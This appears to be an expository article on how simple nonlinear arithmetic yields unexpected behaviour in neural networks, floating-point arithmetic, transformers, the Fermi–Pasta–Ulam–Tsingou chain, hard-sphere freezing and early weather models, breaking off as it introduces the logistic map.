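# Surprising behaviour from simple arithmetic in nonlinear systems, numerical models and large language models

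## Linear and nonlinear arithmetic, and what a language model computes

A digital computer works by adding, multiplying and comparing numbers. Programs that do little else have repeatedly produced results that the people who wrote them did not expect. Physicists found such results in early computer simulations, meteorologists in weather models, and machine-learning researchers in large language models, which produce text by computing a probability for every possible next piece of it. In each case the individual steps are simple enough to check by hand. The unexpected results arise largely because some steps are nonlinear and the output of each step becomes the input of the next.

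### Additivity

A rule f is linear if its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. A rule that does not satisfy this equation is nonlinear. Tripling is linear. For example, 3 × (2 + 5) and 3 × 2 + 3 × 5 both equal 21. Squaring is nonlinear because (2 + 5)² is 49, while 2² + 5² is 29.

Multiplication is therefore linear when an input is multiplied by a fixed number, but nonlinear when two inputs are multiplied together. Comparison is also nonlinear. The most common example in machine learning is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which compares a number with zero and returns the larger of the two. ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 + (−1)) is 0.

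The rule f(x) = 2x + 1 is not linear, because f(1) + f(1) is 6 but f(2) is 5. Mathematicians call a linear rule plus a constant affine. Subtracting the constant makes the rule linear, so people in machine learning usually call affine rules linear too. A "linear layer" generally includes a constant.

Additivity makes surprises less likely because it lets someone predict the whole from the parts. Suppose a machine has 20 on/off switches and one output that is an affine function of their settings. An engineer can measure the output with every switch off, then with each switch on by itself, and use addition to work out the output for all 1,048,576 combinations from those 21 measurements. If the output could follow any rule at all, the engineer would have to test every combination, because even the last untested one could give any result. Most nonlinear rules that people use, such as squaring,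 are much more predictable than that, so nonlinearity allows surprises but doesn't guarantee them.

### Why layers need a nonlinear step

Language models are neural networks, which consist of many units that each perform the same small calculation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) describe it in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function (the activation function) to the total. In their example, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5. The total is 0.87, which the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, turns into 0.70. A layer is a row of units that share the same inputs, and a deep network is a chain of layers.

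Take the activation functions away and the chain collapses. If one layer computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies by 3 and adds 4, the pair computes 6x + 7, which a single layer could have done. With many inputs the weights of a layer form a matrix W and its biases a vector b, and the algebra is the same:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is again one matrix and one vector. A third layer collapses into the first two in the same way, and so does a hundredth. Depth adds no new functions. (This concerns the output as a function of the input. As a function of its weights even a purely linear network is nonlinear, since weights from different layers multiply one another, and that is enough to produce long plateaus in its training.)

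XOR, or "exclusive or", is the smallest task that shows what one layer cannot do. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose an affine rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b gets the first three cases right. Then b must be 0 to get (0,0) right, w₂ must be 1 for (0,1), and w₁ must be 1 for (1,0). With these values, the rule gives 2 for (1,1), but the right answer is 0.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969, as Jurafsky and Martin recount, that rounding the result to yes or no at the end does not make it possible to compute XOR. A perceptron, a single unit that returns 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b exceeds zero and 0 otherwise, cannot compute XOR with any weights. The case (0,0) requires b ≤ 0, (0,1) requires w₂ + b > 0, and (1,0) requires w₁ + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least 0.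 The perceptron therefore returns 1 for (1,1), where XOR is 0.

Two ReLU units in a middle ("hidden") layer solve the problem, with the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | First minus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second unit is zero unless both inputs are on, in which case it cancels the first. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the inputs in the two middle rows, (0,1) and (1,0), which need the same answer, produce the same pair of hidden values. With these two cases merged, a straight line can separate the cases that should give 1 from those that should give 0.

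### What composition does

XOR needs only one bend in the right place. Feeding a bent rule into itself, over and over, does something more dramatic. On the interval from 0 to 1, the rule

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

has a graph like a tent: it climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then descends to 0 again. It uses two ReLU units and has two straight pieces. Now apply T to its own output. While the first tent climbs from 0 to 1, the second goes through its whole course, up and down. While the first descends, the second goes through the whole course again. T(T(x)) therefore has two peaks and four straight pieces. A third application gives eight pieces, and ten applications, which use 20 units in all, give 1,024.

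The same 20 units in one layer would give at most 21 pieces, because each ReLU unit adds at most one kink to the graph. The ten-fold tent has 1,023 kinks, so a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to reproduce it.

Telgarsky (2015) turned this example into a theorem in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. The sum of a function with m straight pieces and one with n pieces has at most m + n pieces, because a new piece can start only where one of the two functions bends. Feeding one function into the other can produce m × n pieces, because each piece of the inner function may cross every bend of the outer one. The test problem is a row of 2ᵏ points labelled alternately 0 and 1. A network with two units in each of 2k layers labels every point correctly. A network with few layers needs an enormous number of units for its output to rise and fall often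 enough. For k = 23, there are about 8.4 million points. A network with 46 layers of two units labels them all correctly, while any network with two layers of up to 512 units each mislabels at least a sixth of them.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to many other kinds of unit and from exact labels to approximation. For k = 20, the theorem gives a ReLU network with about 16,000 layers and 24,000 units whose output differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any ReLU network with 20 layers and a million units. The paper discusses this alongside Johan Håstad's 1986 theorem that shallow circuits of logical gates need exponential size to compute parity, which is XOR with many inputs.

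It is unclear how much this explains about real networks. The tent multiplies its pieces only because each output sweeps the full range from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that if the tent is scaled down to half its height or less, composition only rescales it. The output of the first tent never passes 1/2, so it never reaches the descending side of the second, and ten composed tents have the same two pieces as one. The paper also shows that the advantage of depth depends on how a network's size is measured. If the measure is a norm, roughly the overall size of the weights, then the norm needed for the repeated tent grows exponentially with the number of repetitions, whatever the depth.

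Nor do ordinary networks seem to come near the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, which *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) is the full title of, is

 the work that counted. It proves that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of straight pieces along any line through the space of inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units, and its experiments suggest that the number stays far below exponential after training too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that Telgarsky's theorem does not show that practical tasks have this kind of structure, or that training would find the compact deep network if they did. Composition makes great complexity cheap to write down. Whether a given network contains any of it is a question for measurement.

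### "Linear" networks that are not quite linear

The theorem that stacked linear layers collapse into one assumes exact arithmetic, but computers mostly work with rounded numbers. *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), an OpenAI research post by Jakob Foerster, reports an experiment that exploited this difference.

The common format float32 stores a number in 32 bits: one for the sign, 8 for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. Its smallest positive normal number, here called m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or roughly 10⁻³⁸. The gap between 0 and m is far larger than the gaps between representable numbers just above m, and results that fall into it can become zero. The format includes "denormal" numbers to fill this gap, but TensorFlow, the software used in the experiment, switched them off for operations other than matrix multiplication. Familiar laws of arithmetic then fail, including the rule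 that numbers can be added in any order. For example, the true sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0.9m, which becomes 0, so the total is m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which also becomes 0, so the total is 2.5m.

Foerster built a network with no activation functions and divided its internal values by 2¹²⁵, which pushed them into this region. Foerster trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The usual training method could not exploit the gap, because it relies on derivatives of the idealised formulas, which are linear. Foerster instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the changes that score better. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning*, published earlier in 2017, had presented the method as a form of hill-climbing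 that does not need derivatives passed back through the network.

With the usual method, the linear network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on new ones. With evolution strategies, and values small enough to fall near the gap, it reached more than 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones. OpenAI attributes the gain to the nonlinearity of float32. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the training method and the size of the numbers, and OpenAI reports no run of evolution strategies with numbers of ordinary size, which would separate the two effects.

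Rounding far from zero also breaks additivity. Adding 16,777,216 to a number and then subtracting 16,777,216 should leave the number unchanged. In float32, this turns 1 into 0, because 16,777,217 can't be represented and rounds down, but it leaves 2 unchanged. The blog post *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) explains how *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), a tongue-in-cheek project by a programmer known as Tom 7, builds on this sort of effect.

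Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) have since proved, in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, that a floating-point network whose activation function is the identity (it returns its input unchanged) can reproduce any function on inputs between −1 and 1, up to the rounding of the function's values. In exact arithmetic, the same network could compute only affine functions. They also prove that a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no comparisons or branches, can imitate any floating-point program that takes finite inputs and halts. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training would find them, and Foerster had to shrink the numbers deliberately to get his effect.

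### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a 2017 design with strongly nonlinear steps in every layer, so they do not need rounding to be nonlinear. To continue a piece of text, the program works as follows.

1. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token by its number in the list.
2. It looks up a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, and brings in information about the token's position.
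3. It lets information pass between positions, a step known as attention. Three matrix multiplications turn each vector into a "query", a "key" and a "value". The program multiplies the query at one position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score for each pair. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, takes the weighted sum of the values, and adds the result to the vector at that position.
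4. It puts each vector through a small network of the kind described above: a matrix, an activation function, another matrix. It adds the result to the vector again.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 through all the layers, often dozens of them, each with its own weights. Along the way it rescales the vectors to keep their size under control.
6. It multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the list, and converts the scores into probabilities.
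7. It picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and begins again.

Steps 3 and 6 use the softmax function to convert scores into weights or probabilities. The function replaces each score z with eᶻ, then divides each result by their sum. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. The highest score, 3.2, is two points above the next highest, 1.2, and its probability is about seven times as large.

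Several operations in this list are not additive. The activation function and softmax are nonlinear, attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and the rescaling divides a vector by a measure of its own size. The model also applies these operations repeatedly, since each layer takes the previous layer's output and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

### How training sets the numbers

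The weights, biases and token vectors are the model's parameters, and large models have billions of them. Developers set them to small random numbers, and a training algorithm then adjusts them to reduce the loss, which is the average penalty per token. The penalty for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the fifth token in the softmax example is correct, with probability 0.74, the penalty is 0.30. If the sixth is correct, with probability 0.010, the penalty is 4.6.

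Gradient descent makes this adjustment by computing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moving every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one sweep from the loss back to the first layer, by multiplying the derivatives of successive steps. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with L = c(a + 2b), at a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, where L is −10. The derivatives with respect to a, b and c are −2, −4 and 5. Moving each value by one hundredth of its derivative in the opposite direction gives 3.02, 1.04 and −2.05, which lowers L to −10.455.

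For each score that enters the final softmax, the derivative is the token's probability if the token is wrong, and its probability minus 1 if it is right. In the example above, with the fifth token correct, a small step raises its score in proportion to 0.26 and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Training repeats such steps over vast amounts of text. Developers usually then train the model further on selected examples, or on rewards for good answers, which changes the same parameters by similar means.

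### The vocabulary of size and measurement

Scale means the size of a training run. Researchers measure it in parameters, in tokens of training data, or in the total number of arithmetic operations, which they call compute. When they train a series of models of increasing scale and plot the loss of each, the points often lie close to a smooth curve. A fitted curve of this kind is a scaling law. A common form is

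L = a·C^(−b) + L₀

where L is the loss, C the compute, and a, b and L₀ positive constants fitted to the data. L₀ is the floor that the curve approaches as compute grows. Text is not fully predictable even for an ideal predictor, and a loss above zero would remain. The rest, a·C^(−b), shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows by the same factor. Take b = 0.05 purely as an illustration. Ten times the compute then reduces that part of the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

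The curve describes an average over all kinds of text and has no separate term for translation or long division. Researchers measure performance on those with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Under a rule such as exact match, an answer counts as right only if every token is right, so scoring adds another comparison after those inside the model.

A random seed is a number that determines a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different parameters and sometimes noticeably different scores, so one run at each scale is not enough to tell how much of a difference in scores is due to scale and how much to chance.

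When a calculation of this sort produces a striking result, we can ask whether the result was expected, whether it appeared suddenly as some quantity increased, and whether someone could have forecast it from what was known at the time. These questions are separate, though people often treat the answer to one as an answer to the others. Water comes to the boil suddenly, but any cook expects it and can forecast it with a thermometer. The fall of a fair coin is impossible to forecast in practice, but neither heads nor tails is surprising. OpenAI described it as a surprise that floating-point arithmetic is nonlinear enough for a deep "linear" network to exploit, yet the rules for rounding had been public for decades, and anyone who worked through three additions near 10⁻³⁸ could have seen that additivity fails there.

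## Early computer experiments that contradicted expert expectation

Whether a result is surprising depends on what its observers expected. The physicists who ran the first computer experiments usually had a definite theory of what would happen, so it is easy to see what the results contradicted. They also had to decide whether to trust the machine, because a strange output could be a fact about the system they were studying or an artefact of the method of computing.

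### The chain of springs

In the early 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam wanted a physics problem for MANIAC I, the new computer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. They chose a simplified crystal, a row of identical masses connected by springs, with both ends fixed. Mary Tsingou wrote the program and ran it. If xᵢ is the displacement of mass i from its resting place, its acceleration is

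(xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

The first bracket describes ordinary springs, which pull in proportion to their stretch. The α term makes them slightly nonlinear. Suppose three neighbouring masses have displacements of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and α is 1/4. The linear pull on the middle mass is 0.1, and the nonlinear pull is 0.25 × (0.04 − 0.01), or 0.0075. The program computed the acceleration of every mass, advanced the masses by a short time step, and repeated the calculation.

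Physicists describe the shape of such a chain as a sum of modes. Mode 1 is a single arch from end to end, mode 2 has one arch up and one down, and so on, with as many modes as there are masses. If α is zero, the rule is additive, so each mode moves independently and keeps its energy. Otherwise, the squared terms let energy pass between modes. Squaring a sine wave produces a wave of half the length, so mode 1 passes energy to mode 2, modes 1 and 2 together pass energy to mode 3, and energy can reach higher modes in the same way.

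The experimenters expected the energy to end up evenly shared among the modes, on average. Statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of many particles, predicts this outcome, called equipartition, for such a system. With 32 masses, each mode would hold about 3% of the energy. The experimenters were so confident that this would happen that their stated aim was to measure how fast.

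Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, found that energy stopped spreading among the modes, contrary to expectation. In their first example, 32 masses with α = 1/4 started from rest in the shape of mode 1, and the computer ran for about 30,000 steps. Mode 2 gained energy first, then mode 3, as expected, but only the first few modes ever exchanged much energy. At one point mode 2 had more energy than all the other modes together, after which mode 3 took the lead. Mode 1 eventually returned to within 1% of its starting energy. Dauxois, Peyrard and Ruffo (2005), in *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"*, report that this return took 157 periods of mode 1 and put the shortfall at 3%.

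The energy also moved back and forth among a few modes with a stronger quadratic term, a triangular starting shape or a cubic force. The same happened with a "broken linear" force, whose slope changes when the stretch passes a set value. That force needs only multiplication, addition and a comparison, much like a ReLU unit. Fermi and colleagues, who had expected disorder, compared the energy's movement to that in a compound pendulum, where energy passes from one part to the other and back, and were surprised that a system with 16 or more moving parts could behave in the same way.

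They had some reasons to believe the result. The total energy stayed constant in the computation, as it does in the true equations. They also ran the linear chain, whose exact behaviour they knew, and the computation was accurate to within about 1% even after 10,000 steps or more.

According to *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam, and a mysterious lady* (Dauxois, 2008), the first, shorter runs seemed to confirm that the energy would spread as expected, and the experimenters saw it return almost completely only because one day nobody stopped the computer as planned. The report's title page lists Tsingou among those who did the work but not among those who wrote it up, a distinction that Dauxois says later readers misunderstood. Dauxois proposed adding her name to the problem, which many physicists now call the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou (FPUT) problem.

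Accounts differ on how much Fermi saw before he died in November 1954. Dickman (2026), in *The Science of Unpredictability*, quotes a Los Alamos physicist who believes that Fermi never saw the full paradox. But in a 1972 account included in MacTutor's *Extracts from Mary Tsingou's papers*, James Tuck and Tsingou (by then Mary Menzel) date the discovery to 1953 and recall that Fermi "became quite excited". Tsingou was there, so this is probably the better evidence, even though it comes from almost twenty years later. They also report Fermi remarking that nobody could work out the shape of the string after a few thousand oscillations without calculating it. He had no detailed forecast, so the result contradicted only his general expectation.

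### Why the energy came back

The energy in the FPUT chain came back far too soon for Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem to explain it, though some people who heard about the result thought the theorem did. The theorem implies that almost every motion of a system like this one eventually comes back arbitrarily close to its starting state. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of masses N, as Dauxois and colleagues point out, while the return time in the FPUT chain grows only as about N^2.5.

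Zabusky and Kruskal (1965), in *Interaction of "Solitons" in a Collisionless Plasma*, found a better explanation by treating the chain as a continuous material. For waves that are long compared with the spacing of the masses, this leads to the Korteweg–de Vries equation:

uₜ + u·uₓ + δ²·uₓₓₓ = 0

Here u is proportional to the slope of the chain's shape, uₜ is its rate of change in time, and uₓ and uₓₓₓ are its first and third derivatives along the chain. The nonlinear term u·uₓ makes high parts of a wave travel faster than low parts, so the wave's front steepens. The uₓₓₓ term makes short waves travel at different speeds from long ones, which stops the front from becoming vertical.

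Zabusky and Kruskal solved this equation by computer, starting from a single cosine wave with δ = 0.022. The front steepened and broke up into a train of eight pulses. The pulses were in effect travelling round a ring, so the taller ones, which moved faster, caught up with the shorter ones. When two pulses met, they passed through each other and came out with nearly the same size and shape. Zabusky and Kruskal called the pulses solitons. After about 30 times as long as the front took to steepen, all the pulses arrived almost in phase and nearly rebuilt the original wave. Halfway to that point, the odd-numbered pulses had gathered in one place and the even-numbered ones in another, making a wave with two humps. This accounts for the moment when mode 2 dominated the chain at Los Alamos.

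Dauxois and colleagues think the puzzle would not have lasted a decade if someone had looked at how the chain's shape moved along its length. Physicists usually started from the linear problem, where modes are the natural description, so they plotted the energy of each mode. Solitons are hard to see in such a plot because each pulse is a mixture of many modes.

The University at Buffalo's *Study solves 50-year-old puzzle tied to enigmatic, lone wolf waves* (2016) describes a water-tank experiment that also supported the soliton explanation, producing all eight solitons and the return to the initial state. The match is approximate because water waves slowly lose energy, but rounding errors can't have caused the waves' behaviour in the tank.

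The Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theorem, proved around the early 1960s, gave a more general explanation. It concerns integrable systems, whose motion is a combination of independent regular oscillations, as in the linear chain. If a disturbance to such a system is small enough, and certain technical conditions hold, most motions stay quasi-periodic, meaning that they combine a fixed set of frequencies and keep coming close to earlier states. A small nonlinear term therefore need not spread the energy evenly among the oscillations. It took much longer to show that the theorem covers this chain. According to *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou problem after 70 years* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Bob Rink eventually proved that almost all motions of a chain with fixed ends are quasi-periodic when the energy is low enough.

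### Whether the energy ever spreads

One early objection was that the Los Alamos group had not run the program for long enough. Mason Porter and colleagues (American Scientist, 2009) considered this settled by Tuck and Tsingou's longer runs of 1972, which found "superrecurrences", closer returns to the initial state on a much longer timescale. Zabusky and Kruskal had been more careful, expecting equipartition "only after extremely long times, if ever".

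In *A route to thermalization in the α-Fermi-Pasta-Ulam system* (2014), Onorato, Vozella and colleagues found that the system does reach equipartition, at least for the strengths of nonlinearity they could simulate. They combined α and the initial energy into a single number, ε, which is zero for the linear chain. They simulated a ring of 32 masses, typically about 1,000 times for each setting with different random starting phases, and measured how evenly the energy was spread on average. The time to equipartition grew roughly as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε makes it 256 times as long. They tested values of ε from 0.11 down to 0.0566, and smaller values took too long to simulate. The 1955 run had an ε of roughly 0.012. If the same rule holds there, equipartition would take over 200,000 times as long as at 0.0566.

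The eighth power comes from an argument about resonance. Waves can exchange energy permanently only if both their wave numbers (how many waves fit in the ring) and their frequencies balance. In this chain, no set of three waves satisfies both conditions. Some sets of four do, but with 16, 32 or 64 masses each set is isolated from the others, so energy that enters a set stays there. Sets of six waves overlap and can carry energy through the whole chain. The strength of the six-wave interaction is proportional to ε⁴, and the rate of energy transfer depends on the square of that strength, which gives ε⁸.

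The simulations also included a control, the Toda lattice, which is integrable and whose springs follow an exponential law. These springs differ from the FPUT springs only by terms of order ε² and smaller. If rounding or the time step had been spreading the energy, it should have spread in the Toda lattice too, but it did not.

Onorato and colleagues predict equipartition for any nonlinearity, however weak. This is hard to reconcile with Rink's theorem, although the theorem concerns individual motions of a chain with fixed ends, while the prediction concerns averages over random waves in a ring. Simulations can't settle the question because equipartition would take too long to observe in the regime where the theorem applies. *The role of integrability in Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou-like models* (2025) treats the ordered state seen in 1955 as a long-lived stage before equipartition, but notes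 that at low energies equipartition may never arrive if the KAM theorem applies. *Random initial data and average shock time in the Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou chain* (2025) calls the question open and cites special starting states, called q-breathers, that never reach equipartition.

Real crystals have far more than 32 atoms in a row, and large chains behave differently. In very large chains, sets of four waves overlap too, and Onorato and colleagues expect the wait for energy to spread evenly to grow only as 1/ε⁴. Fu and colleagues report extensive simulations of large systems in which the wait grows as the inverse square of the distance from the nearest integrable system. For the FPUT chain that system is the Toda lattice, which differs from it by order ε², so the two estimates agree. Fermi's expectation may therefore be right for a crystal, even if it is wrong for 32 springs over any period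 that MANIAC could have simulated. Fu and colleagues caution that the answer depends on which is done first, making the chain long or making the nonlinearity weak, and that mathematicians have proved only parts of the theory for large chains.

### Spheres that freeze without attraction

Experts had agreed on what the FPUT run would do and were wrong, but they disagreed about whether a box of hard spheres would crystallise when compressed. Hard spheres are idealised balls that never overlap, bounce without losing energy, and neither attract nor repel one another at a distance.

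In the usual account of freezing, molecules in a cooling liquid attract one another, and below some temperature they move too slowly to escape. Hard spheres do not attract one another, which suggested that they would not freeze. A crystal is also more orderly than a fluid, which seems to mean lower entropy (roughly, fewer possible arrangements), and hard spheres have no drop in energy to offset that loss. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) notes that the virial expansion, the standard series for the pressure of a dense gas, gave no sign of a transition either. However, a theory by John Kirkwood and Elizabeth Monroe had predicted freezing in 1941. *From Hard Spheres and Cubes to Nonequilibrium Maps* (2020) recounts that George Uhlenbeck asked for a show of hands on the question at a meeting in January 1957. The vote was evenly split, as it had been at a meeting in Seattle the previous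 autumn.

Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at Livermore in California, simulated the motion of hard spheres directly. In this method, called molecular dynamics, a program calculates when each pair of spheres would next touch, moves every sphere forward to the earliest of these times, changes the velocities of the two that collide, and repeats the process. In *Phase Transition for a Hard Sphere System* (August 1957), they reported that their results "strongly indicated" a transition from fluid to solid.

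A phase transition is a sharp change in the collective state of a system of many parts as a control variable, such as temperature or density, changes. It is exactly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, some property jumps and the two states can coexist. For hard spheres, the control variable is the fraction of space they fill. *The elusive fluid-and-crystal coexistence state in simulations of monodisperse, hard-sphere colloids* (2024) gives the accepted values as 49.4% for the fluid when it begins to freeze and 54.5% for the crystal it forms, a jump in density of about 10%.

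The reason turned out to be entropy. Spheres stacked in a crystal can fill up to about 74% of space, while spheres packed at random jam at around 64%. At 55%, a regular arrangement therefore leaves each sphere more room to move, and the crystal has higher entropy because this extra freedom outweighs the loss of disorder in the positions.

There was reason to doubt the 1957 simulation because an earlier calculation by Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth had given different pressures. The Rosenbluths used the Monte Carlo method, which has no velocities or collisions. The program picks a sphere, tries a small random move, rejects the move if it would cause an overlap, and averages over the resulting arrangements. *From fifty years ago, the birth of modern liquid-state science* (2016) reports that Alder's group had trouble establishing the transition at first, and that Kirkwood and others suspected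 for a while that the Monte Carlo method was flawed.

Because of this disagreement, Wood and Jacobson repeated the Monte Carlo work at Los Alamos and reported it in *Preliminary Results from a Recalculation of the Monte Carlo Equation of State* (1957). Their new results for 32 spheres agreed rather well with Alder and Wainwright's. The two methods have little in common apart from the rule that spheres cannot overlap, so a mistake specific to one, such as wrong collision times in molecular dynamics or a poor choice of random moves in Monte Carlo, would not affect the other. The agreement was therefore strong evidence that neither kind of mistake had produced the result.

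These simulations were weaker evidence for a true phase transition, because both groups used small numbers of spheres and a small system can't have an exactly sharp transition. *Studies in Molecular Dynamics. II* (Alder and Wainwright, 1960) covered systems of 4 to 500 spheres and left open whether a first-order transition existed until someone could study larger ones. In 1968 William Hoover and Francis Ree calculated the conditions under which the fluid and solid would be in equilibrium. In 1986 Peter Pusey and William van Megen saw freezing in laboratory suspensions of tiny particles that behave almost like hard spheres (*Hard Spheres*, 2009). Nobody now disputes the transition, but according to the 2024 paper on coexistence, no simulation of identical, purely repulsive spheres had by then reported a fluid separating on its own into lasting regions of fluid and crystal.

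### An atmosphere that blew up

In 1956 the meteorologist Norman Phillips published a computer model of the general circulation, the worldwide pattern of winds. It was the first whose output looked much like real weather maps. The model "blew up" after about a month of simulated weather, according to *Arakawa's Computation Device*, a history page from the American Institute of Physics.

The real atmosphere clearly does not behave this way, but it was hard to tell what had gone wrong, since the same program had just produced a month of plausible weather. In a 1959 paper called "An Example of Non-Linear Computational Instability", Phillips traced the problem to the way nonlinear terms behave on a grid.

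A weather model that stores the wind at grid points spaced h apart can't represent a wave shorter than 2h. Nonlinear terms multiply waves together, and the products include shorter waves. *Momentum Advection*, a textbook chapter on atmospheric modelling, explains that these products can be too short for the grid to represent. They then appear as longer waves that have the same values at the grid points, an error known as aliasing.

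The equation uₜ + u·uₓ = 0, which is the Korteweg–de Vries equation without its last term, shows how this can destroy a calculation. It moves each value of u at a speed equal to that value, so it never produces a value above the starting maximum. On a grid with spacing h, the simplest way to estimate the slope at a point is to subtract the previous value from the next one and divide by 2h. If the values at successive points are 0, a, −a, 0, a, −a and so on, with a positive, they form a sine wave of length 3h. The zeros don't change, because u·uₓ is zero there. Where the value is a, the estimated slope is (−a − 0)/2h, so u grows at the rate a²/2h. Where the value is −a, u falls at the same rate. The pattern therefore keeps its shape as a grows, and a becomes infinite at time 2h/a₀, where a₀ is its starting value.

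The cause is aliasing. When u is a wave of length 3h, the product u·uₓ contains a wave of length 1.5h, which is too short for the grid to represent. At the grid points, this shorter wave has the same values as a wave of length 3h, so it reinforces the original wave.

Runaway growth of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. If a program starts with 1.01 and repeatedly squares it, the result is only 1.37 after five rounds but about 27,000 after ten. A San José State University page on Phillips's instability describes the same pattern, in which a nonlinear calculation may look stable until one term exceeds a critical size, after which the values explode.

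Changing how the program computes the nonlinear term can prevent this false growth. In the example above, the program can replace the u that multiplies the slope with the average of u at the point and its two neighbours. Any three neighbouring values add up to zero, so the average is zero and the false growth disappears. With this change, the sum of the squares of u, a measure of energy, stays constant for any starting pattern, apart from errors due to the time step. Zabusky and Kruskal used this formula in their soliton calculation. Akio Arakawa devised a more elaborate method on the same principle for weather models. *A Pioneer of Climate Modelling and Prediction* (ThatsMaths, 2019) credits schemes that conserve such quantities with overcoming the instability Phillips had found.

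### Telling a result from an artefact

A natural way to check a computer result that looks wrong is to repeat the calculation with a shorter time step. If the strange feature shrinks, the time step probably caused it. If it stays, the time step probably didn't cause it, but another part of the method might have. For example, in the growing pattern above, with h = 1 and a starting at 1, time steps of 0.1 and the simplest updating rule give a = 1.88 at time 1. Shorter steps bring a closer to 2, the exact solution of the grid equations, so they reproduce the artefact more accurately.

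Checking a quantity that should stay constant would expose this error at once, because the sum of the squares grows from the first step. Fermi and colleagues checked the energy of their chain this way. But the check is far less useful when a programmer builds the conservation law into the method. Zabusky and Kruskal's scheme conserves momentum exactly even if something else is wrong with it, so constant momentum in their runs is little evidence that the solitons are real.

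In Japan in the 1960s, Nobuhiko Saito and Hajime Hirooka simulated a nonlinear chain similar to the one studied at Los Alamos, without knowing about that work. They pulled on the first mass with a constant force instead of starting from a sine wave, and they too failed to find the thermal equilibrium they expected. Dauxois and colleagues report that the pair, who were new to computing, hesitated to publish because they feared they had made a mistake, and went ahead only after learning that Fermi's group had found much the same thing. Because the two groups used different programs, machines and starting states, a programming error became a much less likely explanation for either result.

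Theory can help check a computed result. Morikazu Toda used exact solutions for the lattice named after him to estimate when the energy in the FPUT chain should return. For 32 masses, α = 1/4 and a starting wave of height 1, his formula gives about 138 periods of mode 1, compared with the observed 157. A program error would be unlikely to produce a figure so close to an estimate derived from the equations. But theory can also mislead. An earlier theory had made the return look like a mistake, and if the computer had stopped early, the experimenters would have had no reason to question that theory.

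There is no obvious point at which a simulation has run long enough. A short run of the FPUT chain seems to show energy spreading, a longer one shows it returning to where it started, and in chains with stronger nonlinearity a far longer one shows it spreading again. Phillips's model looked sound only for the first month. In the hard-sphere work, the same problem applied to the number of particles. Edward Lorenz later found a weather model in which two almost identical runs eventually diverge completely, so agreement between runs stops being a usable test. With language models, researchers suspect the arithmetic less often and argue mainly about whether artefacts come from how the answers are scored.

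## Sensitive dependence and bifurcation in exact, simple rules

Fermi's group and Phillips needed some of the largest computers of their day to meet their surprises. A rule with one variable can behave just as oddly, and a pocket calculator is enough to see it. The logistic map is

x → r·x·(1 − x)

where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a fixed number from 0 to 4. Biologists use it as a crude model of a population that breeds once a year. Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, r sets the rate of growth, and the factor 1 − x slows growth as the population gets crowded. The rule multiplies x by itself, so it is nonlinear.

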